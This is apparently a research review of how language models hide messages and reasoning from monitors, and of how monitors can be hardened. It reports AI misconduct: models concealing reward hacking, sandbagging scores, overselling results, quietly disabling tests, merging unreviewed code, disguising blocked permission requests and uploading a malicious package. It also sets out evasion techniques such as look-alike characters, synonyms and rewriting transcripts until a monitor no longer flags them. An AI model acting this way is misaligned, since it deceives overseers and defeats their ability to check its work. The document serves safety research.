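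A successful recovery is good evidence that information passed through the text, because the decoder was never given the private message and there are far too many short phrases for it to guess the right one often. But it doesn't show how the decoder recovered the message. In the 946 unexplained cases, the encoder may have used a pattern the verifier doesn't cover, or the decoder may have found part of the phrase and guessed the rest.

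The decoders probably guessed some of the messages. Two of the six rules specified exactly where in the reply each letter had to go. Under those two rules, decoders recovered 294 messages that the encoder had placed incorrectly and missed 59 that it had placed correctly.

A failed recovery is harder to interpret because the decoder can miss a message that is there. End-to-end recovery would count the 168 cases where the decoder missed a verifiable message as failed hiding. These are about 7% of the failures, and the true share could be higher because the verifier checks for only some patterns. Likewise, if recovery falls after a defence is applied, the defence may have removed the message or may only have made it unreadable to that particular decoder.

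The number of hidden messages recovered can depend heavily on which model decodes them. The researchers gave Gemini, GPT and Claude the same 158 replies. Gemini had written almost all of them, and they all hid messages by the same method. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT 19 and Claude one, although all three had the rule.

To find out why, they gave Claude and GPT 72 of Gemini's replies, which covered several patterns, and instructions for finding the hidden symbols. Claude then recovered 57 messages, up from 5, and GPT recovered 30, up from 16. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols, GPT reconstructed all 72 messages and Claude 56. GPT had therefore failed because it couldn't find the symbols, and Claude had failed mostly for the same reason. An auditor who used one company's model to check another's replies might find nothing, even with the right instructions.

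### Patterns that the instructions had not specified

The verifier's first version covered only the forms the rules obviously implied. After reading some of the replies, Tailor and colleagues added procedures for less direct patterns, and these reconstructed the private message in another 706 replies. Gemini wrote 675 of them, which is 28% of all its replies. Claude wrote 23 and GPT wrote 8.

This was less of an independent invention than it sounds. The instructions told the models how to transform the message but often left open how the result should appear in the answer. Inserting it literally would have looked suspicious, so the models had a reason to find another form. It is more surprising that decoders recovered 647 of these messages, because they had the rule but hadn't been told which form the encoder had used. GPT-4's ability to settle on a simple scheme with a copy of itself may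 have been an early version of the same skill.

Searching thousands of texts for many possible patterns can produce matches by chance. To test for this, the researchers paired each of 1,500 replies with a private message that it was not supposed to contain and ran the added procedures again. They found no matches, so the rate of chance matches for messages like these is probably below about 0.2%, too low for coincidence to plausibly explain 706 matches. The control doesn't show that a model chose a pattern deliberately, or that the decoder used the same pattern as the verifier.

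The added procedures also changed the models' ranking. With the original verifier, GPT had the highest share of replies with a verifiable message, at 49.4%, and Gemini had the lowest, at 42.8%. With the expanded verifier, Gemini had the highest share, at 71.0%, on the same replies. A comparison of models' hiding abilities can therefore depend mainly on which patterns the evaluator checked for.

### Changing one character

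Tailor and colleagues next tested whether a decoder follows the hidden text. They took replies whose messages Gemini had recovered, edited the replies to encode a slightly or completely different message, and confirmed the change with the verifier. They kept the decoder's instructions the same.

| Edit to the hidden message | Tests | Gemini returned the original | Gemini returned the new message | Other answer |
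|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the surrounding text changed | 60 | 59 | – | 1 |
| Whole message replaced | 49 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| One character changed | 58 | 44 | 4 | 10 |

After a one-character change, the reply no longer contained the original message exactly, but Gemini still returned that message in 44 of 58 cases. An experimenter who scored the answers against the original would have counted all 44 as successful recoveries.

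Gemini most likely corrected what looked like a spelling mistake. When the hidden phrase "media molds us" was changed to "meeia molds us", Gemini returned the original. When "virtual care here" was changed to "virtual case here", which is still made of English words, it returned the new phrase. The full replacements show that Gemini was reading the text rather than remembering or inventing an answer.

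A message that appears to be recovered can therefore make a channel look more precise than it is. This matters little for a message such as "wait until Friday", because a reader who fixes typing errors will usually understand it. For the same reason, a defence that damaged only an occasional character would probably not stop a message in plain English. Passwords and encryption keys have no familiar spelling that would help a reader correct errors, so results from short English phrases may not apply to them.

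### Hiding a message is easier than hiding reasoning

In these tests, the encoder already knows what it wants to hide. A model trying to hide a plan from a monitor that reads its chain of thought has a harder task, because it has to work out the plan in hidden form. Schulz and colleagues call this steganographic reasoning, which means using text to reason about one topic while appearing to reason about another. They compared it with passing a known message and with reasoning in an unreadable format that isn't disguised as innocent text.

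Researchers gave eight frontier models a rule and worked examples, then asked them to hide either supplied numbers or the steps of a calculation in the opening of an ordinary answer. GPT-5-mini monitored the answers. In several combinations of model and rule, the model hid supplied numbers accurately without looking suspicious to the monitor, but almost none of the combinations succeeded with a calculation. Models typically encoded the first few steps correctly and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models computed those steps internally and wrote them down, but could not read them back to continue the calculation.

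Training narrowed the gap between passing hidden messages and hidden reasoning but did not close it. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, Qwen3.6-35B learned to pass messages almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. Its accuracy at hidden reasoning was still only 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on finished examples worked better, but models took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn hidden reasoning as to learn to pass messages, and some never learned hidden reasoning.

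The exception was a cover task that involved many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 managed hidden reasoning there without training and solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models failed. At least one frontier model is therefore capable of hidden reasoning in favourable conditions, though Schulz and colleagues say nobody has yet observed it in a production model. They also repeated the work of Zolkowski and colleagues and concluded that the small sign of hidden reasoning reported there probably had another explanation.

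This makes short secrets passed between agents a more immediate concern for monitoring than long plans worked out in hidden reasoning. In the experiments, the models had to hide their reasoning in the answer, with the chain of thought switched off, because models have limited control over their chains of thought. Hiding reasoning in the chain of thought could be even harder.

### Whether monitors notice

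Tailor and colleagues had a monitor rate replies for suspicion from 0 to 10, without showing it the rule or the hidden message. They compared these scores with scores for harmless replies by the same model to the same requests. For one group of Gemini's replies, the monitor would rate a reply with a hidden message as more suspicious than a harmless one 98% of the time, counting ties as half. For another group, which Gemini wrote under the same rule but in a different pattern, the figure was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

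The two groups answered partly different requests, so the pattern may not explain the whole difference. Many of these replies also barely read like ordinary text. One example in the paper is a passage about sport so stilted that a human reader would probably notice something was wrong. Recovery rates count such a reply as a success, which is another reason not to treat them as rates of successful evasion.

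In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a detector for hidden messages at a low rate of false alarms. Software hid the messages in replies from two small open-weight models, so the test measures the detector rather than the models' ability to hide messages. The detector combined a fixed scan for suspicious characters with a classifier based mostly on how predictable the words were. They set it to flag about 1% of harmless replies, and it flagged one of 104.

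| Kind of hidden message | Flagged, out of 104 |
|---|---|
| A control that the fixed scan is designed to catch | 104 |
| High capacity, about one bit per token | 51 |
| Low capacity, one to four bits per reply | 1 |

The detector caught exactly half of the hidden messages overall, but almost none of the low-capacity ones. A more sensitive setting stopped 72 of the 104 low-capacity messages, but it also flagged 35 of the 104 harmless replies, and few operators could investigate a third of their legitimate traffic.

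Four bits can encode only 16 prearranged meanings, so a single missed reply may not matter much. A thousand replies could carry up to 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters of plain text. The detector judged each reply separately. A monitor that pooled evidence across replies might do better, since small statistical differences add up.

Dimgba and Williams also found that a decoder can appear to recover a message when nothing useful has survived. After they rewrote the replies containing high-capacity messages, the decoder still returned 946 bits that they could compare with the originals. Of these, 469 (49.6%) were correct, about what random guessing would achieve.

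A developer with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs of a hidden message that don't appear in the text. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, fine-tuned models to leak secrets from their prompts. Simple classifiers trained on the activations detected the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in these models than in the originals. A follow-up by Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), *Now You (Still) See Me*, found that further training could stop such classifiers from detecting the leaks while the leaks continued, but that specially designed test data made them detectable again. In both studies, the researchers knew which secret they were looking for.

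Anwar and colleagues propose a measure called the steganographic gap, which compares agents that understand a code with agents that don't. In controlled tests, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitoring agent. Ambiguous cases outside the laboratory are harder, because an auditor cannot measure the gap directly without an agent known to understand the supposed code. For example, Anwar and colleagues reproduce reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that contains strange word choices, and say it is unclear whether this was an attempt at encoding or a harmless quirk.

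### Ability and inclination

Tailor and colleagues told their encoders to hide a message from a monitor, gave them a rule, and paired them with a decoder that had the same rule and expected a message. The results show what models can do under those conditions but don't measure how often a model would try to evade a monitor without being told to.

The verifier would not work as a monitor either, because it can only check for a message specified in advance. A real monitor would have to check each reply for every message of concern. The control experiment can't rule out a chance-match rate of 0.2%. That rate would be negligible for one candidate message, but checking 10,000 candidates could produce about 20 false matches in every reply.

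Even when researchers ask for hidden messages, recovery rates depend on a model's willingness as well as its ability. *StegoMemory* (2026) reports that 13 older models, on average, refused such requests 21% of the time, produced a faulty encoding 24% of the time and succeeded 56% of the time. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 48% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, mostly because Opus refused 42% of the requests and DeepSeek only 6%. When they attempted the task, Opus succeeded 83% of the time and DeepSeek 84%.

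A case study by Motwani and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model is inclined to hide messages, although the researchers gave it a way to do so. They gave a GPT-4 agent confidential investment information, told it several times not to share it, and said that an overseer was reading its output. The agent refused to give the information to a user until the researchers supplied shared knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer supposedly lacked. It then passed the information on, even though the instructions against sharing it remained.

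In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which a sender and receiver are given no code. The sender knows which of four network connections is malicious but is told to keep this confidential. It writes a summary of a public report for the receiver, which then chooses a connection to block. A monitor screens each summary and rejects unsupported content or apparent disclosure. The pair scores a point whenever the receiver blocks the malicious connection. Each pair played 60 rounds, and the researchers ran ten games for each sender.

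| Sender | Final messages delivered | Receiver correct | Correct without its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.0% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Sol played the receiver and the monitor in every game. With Sol or Terra as sender, the receiver gradually learned to infer the answer from small differences in wording, and the monitor approved every final message. When Dineen and colleagues replaced Sol's summary with one it had written for a different connection, the receiver chose that connection in all 160 tests, which is strong evidence that the wording conveyed the secret.

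The low scores are less informative about whether a model was willing to disclose the secret. Sonnet scored below chance because the monitor rejected nearly all of its final messages, and each rejection counted as an error. A sender that tried clumsily to disclose the secret could get the same score as one that added innocent but unsupported details. Opus communicated successfully in only three of its ten games.

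This experiment is better evidence about monitor evasion than any test with a supplied rule, because the secret was revealed despite explicit instructions to the contrary. However, it does not show that models are inclined to evade monitors, because the scoring rewarded the disclosure that the instructions forbade, and the same pair repeated the same small task 60 times with feedback after every round.

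The leak may also have been accidental, though that would do the same damage to an operator who needs to keep the secret. A sender that knows the answer may word its summaries slightly differently for each connection without any plan, and a receiver can learn to read those differences. In a simpler version, where the sender chose among four fixed sentences, Sol kept using one particular sentence for one secret even after the researchers had erased its history. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance.

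The monitor had a large disadvantage because it read each summary without the earlier exchanges, while the receiver could compare them all. When Sol was the sender, the receiver was still right 95.6% of the time with only the last eight rounds. A monitor given those eight rounds and their outcomes might have learned to decode the summaries too.

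## Evidence from training runs, deployed agents and outside audits

In most experiments on hidden messages, researchers told the models to hide something. Training runs and deployed agents give some evidence of what models do without such instructions. They also show how training can make concealment a habit.

### How a penalty can hide conduct without stopping it

In reinforcement learning, models sometimes find shortcuts to a high score, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that reasons in writing often mentions a shortcut before taking it, so a developer might penalise reasoning that mentions one. The model can then avoid the penalty by working honestly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

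Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for each attempt at a task is the share of tests it passes. An honest attempt scores 0.4 and a shortcut scores 1, but a penalty of 0.8 applies if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. A common form of reinforcement learning balances the score against how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The best balance gives each kind of attempt a new share proportional to

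old share × e^(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. With β = 0.25, the rounded results are:

| Kind of attempt | Before training | After training without the penalty | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 17% | 51% |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 25% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 5% | 14% | 40% |

The penalty does some good here by reducing how often the model takes shortcuts, but shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention become almost three times as common. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could notice five in six of the unpenalised model's shortcuts, but only one in six of the penalised model's.

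The calculation does not include a monitor or a wish to deceive. Training can reinforce the omission as long as the model occasionally leaves out the mention by chance.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, warned that putting direct pressure on a model's reasoning during training could teach it to hide misbehavior. OpenAI later avoided putting such pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning for the same reason.

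### Google's accidental penalty

Google later made this mistake in a real training run when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

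| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features of the solutions, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The ones the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Shortcut-related terms fell by more than half, so a developer who tracked only those terms would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by that much too. The much steeper fall in terms may mean that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

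Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence of a learned habit, because the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned grew during training only when the grader could see the reasoning. But this was one small run, and that share depends on how accurately Google identified shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run with visible reasoning.

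Better parsing would not have helped the monitor, because the missing sentences were never in the output. Some models may also need little training to leave such sentences out. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark that measures how well models control their chain of thought.

### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale, with less clear effects. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards read the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet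 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes at least one earlier, separate accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. It suggests that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this:

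1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 0.9998

The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

Redwood thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. It guesses that this is mainly because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, and sometimes think in the answer, so training that penalises something in an answer could affect the reasoning too. It suspects that neither accident is the main cause. If Redwood is right, the model itself writes some of its reasoning in the answer field, and a judge that received only the reasoning field would miss it even if the parser worked perfectly.

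Models can also learn such habits from older models' transcripts. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from older models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing a new model's reward would not remove a habit it had learned from those transcripts.

Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview used a code in its reasoning on mathematics problems. It replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, which should have hurt performance if the model relied on the exact wording, but performance did not drop. Anthropic ran this test on an earlier version of the model that had already completed most of its reinforcement learning. The result doesn't cover other subjects, and a paraphrase test cannot reveal reasoning that the model never wrote down.

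Anthropic also tested the monitor that it uses to look for reward hacking during training. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic shortcuts. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of the detected ones to make them less noticeable:

- With one attempt at each, it reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every shortcut still registered as a severe issue.
- With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it brought about 40% of the shortcuts below that threshold.

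Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train models against this monitor. That is fair as long as the monitor stays out of training. But Anthropic's reward code read the reasoning even though Anthropic had not intended it to, and reinforcement learning can give a model far more than 50 chances to learn what a grader penalises.

### Weakened review in real coding sessions

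Evidence from ordinary use comes mainly from coding agents, because their sessions are plentiful and leave detailed transcripts. Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined about 8,600 sessions from its own staff and a public collection called SWE-chat (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). A language-model judge checked the sessions for overselling success and for monitor evasion, which Zhang defines as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

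Claude Fable drafted the judge's rubric from an informal description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts, and people at Transluce reviewed it and rewrote parts. The rubric contained a definition, a procedure for deciding, and worked examples. For each session, the judge recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant, as with blatant and persistent misconduct, or have serious consequences, as with sending unreviewed code straight into a live product.

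| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Public (SWE-chat) | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Publicly reported monitor evasion amounts to about 95 sessions. Among other things, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation and falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. Some reasoned that they should not disable tests but then quietly disabled them.

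These results provide little evidence about hidden text. An agent that merges unreviewed code has evaded a reviewer, but the transcript may show exactly what it did. The judge read stored transcripts, so it could not detect anything the software had failed to record. The 1.9% therefore does not estimate how often agents use formatting, truncation or control tokens to mislead a monitor. That rate could be much lower, or the judge could have missed many cases.

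One example of overselling shows why it matters which part of the output a monitor reads. An agent converting a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary for the user marked the conversion as complete. A monitor that read only the summary would have missed the deletion, even though no software had lost any text.

The large difference between the two collections is hard to interpret. Zhang warns against comparing models because each one handled a different, non-random set of sessions, and the same problem applies to comparing the collections. Transluce's staff may have given clearer permissions, set easier tasks or used other models. The near absence of severe cases in their sessions suggests that the judge rarely reports them falsely in ordinary work, although the public sessions may have contained more ambiguous situations. There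 could still have been one severe case, since one in 3,671 rounds to 0.0%.

### Concealed actions by Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed account of concealment by a leading model is the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all by earlier versions of the model. In most of them, the model acted recklessly to complete a task, but in rare cases it also tried to hide what it had done.

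| What the model did | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Found an exact answer by a forbidden method, then made sure its own answer was not too accurate | It stated this aim in its reasoning |
| Disguised a request for extra permissions after Claude Code's auto mode had blocked it | Auto mode blocked the second attempt too |
| Added a false note to a command, describing it as a rehearsal that would post nothing | The command was denied, and automated monitoring later surfaced the session |
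| Tried to manipulate a judge that kept rejecting its work | Automated monitoring surfaced the session, and the reasoning named the tactic |
| Considered how to keep a grader from noticing certain actions | Researchers found this in the network's internal activity, with nothing in the written reasoning |
| Chose a less impressive result, itself based on cheating, to look less suspicious | A judge flagged the transcript and a researcher read it |

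In another case, the model edited files without permission and then made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. Researchers examined the network's activity during episodes in which the model hid its actions, and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. Anthropic concludes that the model knew it was being deceptive, even where its reasoning left this unclear. This evidence is suggestive, but it depends on how well researchers have identified what each pattern of activity represents.

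Few of the incidents resemble the formatting failures in the vLLM bug reports. The closest happened when the classifier that approves commands was out of service. The model sometimes encoded its commands to get around the block, but this didn't work. Anthropic says the attempts it detected to bypass restrictions were never subtle and appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

The false note about a rehearsal is more relevant to monitor design. The command and the note were both visible but contradicted each other. A parser would have extracted both correctly, but a careless judge might still have treated the note as true.

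Clear cover-ups were rarer still, at fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and Anthropic's monitoring found none by the final version. However, the last case in the table involved the final version, during a test of its ability to do AI research. Its reasoning included a concern that a near-perfect score would make a human reviewer suspect cheating, so it submitted a result with a lower score. The reasoning also cited a comment in the test's code as a sign that such behaviour might be allowed.

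Testing before internal release did not catch the most worrying conduct. Anthropic had set aside 24 hours for about a dozen kinds of assessment, but the auditing software struggled to imitate very long sessions on networked computers. Rarity was another obstacle. If clear cover-ups happened in one of every million sessions, 100,000 realistic test sessions would have less than a 10% chance of including even one:

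1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.095

Reasoning that a monitor can read in full may still mislead it. In a later incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic says the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A monitor that believed this reasoning could have mistaken a real attack for an exercise.

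Sometimes the reasoning is also more candid than the answer. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that broke an explicit rule after an unexpected tool response. It hid the violation from the user, but in its reasoning it discussed doing so. The reasoning of Transluce's overselling agent was similarly more candid than its answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

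### What outside auditors have found

Companies choose what to put in their system cards, so outside checks are valuable. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that staff from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week exercise.

Other audits have had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have found an incident that was missing from both the report and Anthropic's records. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

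METR's overall judgement in October 2026 was that current systems "still seem relatively bad" at concealing misconduct from human reviewers (Rein, 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*). Recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours.

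This is compatible with the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, since a model may not notice a vulnerability or may have no reason to use it. Models may be getting more opportunities to evade monitoring, though. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that its pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable.

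### Concealment that leaves no record

Rein's judgement is based on incidents that somebody discovered. Any conduct that a model hid successfully would be missing from the record, so known cases will tend to make models look clumsier than they are.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of clumsy attempts at concealment and 5% of skilful ones. If 10 of 100 attempts were skilful, reviewers would catch on average 81 clumsy attempts and 0.5 skilful ones, so skilful attempts would make up about 0.6% of known cases. If 50 of the 100 were skilful, they would still make up only about 5%. In both cases, almost all the attempts in incident reports would be clumsy ones.

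The record is still informative about individual models. A model that could reliably hide its conduct should not keep leaving obvious traces, as early versions of Mythos Preview often did. This argument is weaker for a model that is skilled only at certain tasks, and it does not apply to accidental losses, which bug trackers probably also under-represent.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by assigning the misconduct themselves, so that they know about the attempts that go undetected as well as those that are caught. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for agents, researchers pair each ordinary task with a harmful side task and tell the agent to complete both without looking suspicious. Anthropic found that when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in roughly 4% to 5% of runs, compared with 0% to 3% for the older Opus 4.6. Given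 more room to reason, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt and the monitor caught it. Mythos Preview more often kept its written reasoning to the main task.

These rates are low but could understate the danger. The secret was in the prompt, which may make it harder to keep than one that exists only inside the network. Anthropic also did not train the model specifically for the test. It acknowledges that the model can probably recognise these tasks as tests and might deliberately do badly on them.

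A model might also evade testing by misbehaving so rarely that a limited test never includes a case. Anthropic tested this by telling models to take a harmless action in 1% of coding tasks. It sampled each of five versions of the test 4,000 times, so the target was about 40 actions per version. Mythos Preview took the action twice when the prompt supplied a random identifier and 18 times when the prompt suggested a method for making random choices. In the other three versions it never took the action, usually because it reasoned that a 1% chance meant the answer should be no. The model therefore seems to have been unable to misbehave rarely on purpose, at least without help. Behavior can also be rare for other reasons, such as when it depends on an unusual software fault.

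Tests are also less reliable if models recognise them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, internal readings indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of this influence. A model might behave better when it thinks it is being tested, in which case audits would understate the risk. But Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package while writing that its world was simulated, so the belief could also make a model more reckless.

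## How monitors can be hardened, and how well each measure is supported

Developers can fix most accidental losses in the software between the model and the monitor, but they can only partly counter meaning hidden in fluent text. Researchers have run controlled tests of output grammars, paraphrasing and activation readers. The case for better record-keeping rests mainly on bug reports and long experience in other areas of computer security.

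| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain output to a grammar | Malformed tool calls | Controlled tests, which also found serious side effects |
| Keep raw token ids | Text lost in decoding or parsing | Bug reports |
| Use canonical forms and visible labels | Equivalent or invisible characters | A training experiment and Unicode standards |
| Give executor and monitor one parsed object | Parser disagreement | Android and network security |
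| Check completeness | Truncation and missing records | Bug reports |
| Keep tamper-evident logs | Later changes to the record | Standard cryptography |
| Fail closed | Unreadable output that nobody checks | Incidents and measured error rates |
| Paraphrase the output | Hidden messages | Controlled tests with mixed results |
| Read activations | Facts missing from the text | Controlled tests with mixed results |

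### Constraining output to a grammar

Malformed tool calls are a problem for monitoring because programs repair them in different ways. Constrained decoding stops a model from writing them. Before each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose them. A token limit can still leave a call malformed by cutting it short.

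*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies a grammar only where one is needed. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that opens a tool call. The software then enforces the format of that tool's arguments, after which the model writes freely again. The method adds almost no delay, and vLLM and SGLang both include it. However, the software would treat a misspelled tag as free text.

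The benefit depends on how often a model gets the format wrong. *ToolSpec* (2026) reports that two families of open-weight models followed the required format more than 99% of the time without this help. But if errors were independent, an agent with even a 1% error rate would have a 63% chance of making at least one malformed call in 100.

Constraints can also change what the model decides. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 that didn't, in English and Korean. The grammar allowed only ten tool names and "None", so the models could still decline to call a tool. With this constraint, the models correctly declined less often than when they wrote freely in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points. The constraint improved the choice of tool when a request needed one.

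A grammar normally restricts which tokens a model can output and also makes it stop early, so Lee measured the two effects separately. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20 points, and restricting the tokens raised it by 19.5. The gain came mostly from making answers readable. Of the 698 failures that the restriction turned into correct decisions to decline, 545 had contained no readable answer.

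A grammar that restricts a judge's verdict to "safe" or "unsafe" can hide failures, because the judge will return a readable verdict even when it would otherwise have written nonsense. If the grammar also allows an answer such as "cannot tell", that answer gives the operator a reason to send the case to a person.

Lee also recorded how much probability the models put on tokens that the grammar forbade. Up to about 48%, this figure did not predict how much the constraint harmed an answer, but above that it was a strong predictor. A developer could log the figure to find where the grammar overrode the model, which the finished transcript does not show.

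At worst, a grammar can prevent tool calls altogether. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) gave seven models tasks that required outside information. All seven called tools every time when they could answer in any format. When the answer also had to fit a JSON schema, the six open-weight models made no tool calls, even when the settings required one. For the Qwen models, the researchers traced this to the serving software, where the schema's grammar never allowed the character that opens a tool call. One model wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in a required field without having searched, and a monitor that checked only the format would have passed that reply.

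Li, Zhang and Lv restored the tool calls by running the model twice, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and no tools. vLLM's current code can avoid the extra model call by using a grammar that accepts either a tool call or an answer that fits the schema. When it cannot build such a grammar, it logs a warning and applies only the schema, so tool calls could still disappear.

### Keeping the raw token ids

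If a log contains the raw token ids, an investigator can rerun the decoder and parser to find where text was lost. Such a log would have preserved the overwritten reasoning and the dropped tool calls in the vLLM bug reports. It would have preserved the tokens that vLLM discarded after a false end-of-output marker only if it had recorded them before vLLM discarded them.

Serving software already handles the token ids, so saving them mostly requires storage. vLLM gives each parser the ids along with the decoded text. Its gpt-oss parser works directly from the ids. Its general parser uses only the text for a complete reply, but for a streamed reply it also uses the ids, for example to detect where the reasoning ends.

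Storing token ids takes little space. An id from gpt-oss's vocabulary fits in 18 bits, and even at four bytes each, a million ids take about 4 megabytes, roughly as much as the text itself. Who can access them is a bigger concern, because the ids preserve unfiltered reasoning and any passwords the agent has read. The operator also has to save the versions of the tokenizer, chat template and parser, or an investigator may not be able to reproduce the fault.

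Developers who use a hosted model that returns only text cannot adopt this measure. Other developers can use it to diagnose faults, but not to detect them.

### Canonical forms and visible characters

Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Skaf and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to solve problems while a fixed rule searched its reasoning for banned text. The model learned to replace banned characters with similar-looking Unicode characters, and banned words with synonyms. Unicode compatibility normalization would undo some of the character changes and a list of look-alikes could catch others, but neither would affect the synonyms.

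Conversion can also change a text's meaning, so a monitor should search the canonical copy but keep the original for judging. Keeping both roughly doubles the text to store, and a judge that reads both costs more to run.

Tool calls also need a canonical form. When a call contains the city name "Zürich", vLLM's gpt-oss parser replaces the "ü" with an escape code if it returns the whole call at once, but leaves it unchanged if it streams the call. A fixed rule that searched the raw string for the city could match one version and miss the other. Comparing the parsed values would match both.

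Some characters are invisible, and decoding can remove control tokens or turn them into ordinary-looking text. A transcript viewer can show labels such as "end of turn" in their place. It should generate the labels from the token ids, because the text alone doesn't show whether the model produced a real control token or spelled one out. The software that builds a judge's prompt has to encode any markers in the transcript as ordinary tokens. Developers should check the resulting ids, because the standard option for encoding markers this way misses tool markers in many configurations.

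The main drawback of visible labels is clutter. They also don't help with messages hidden in visible formatting, such as the style of a heading or list.

### One parsed object for the executor and the monitor

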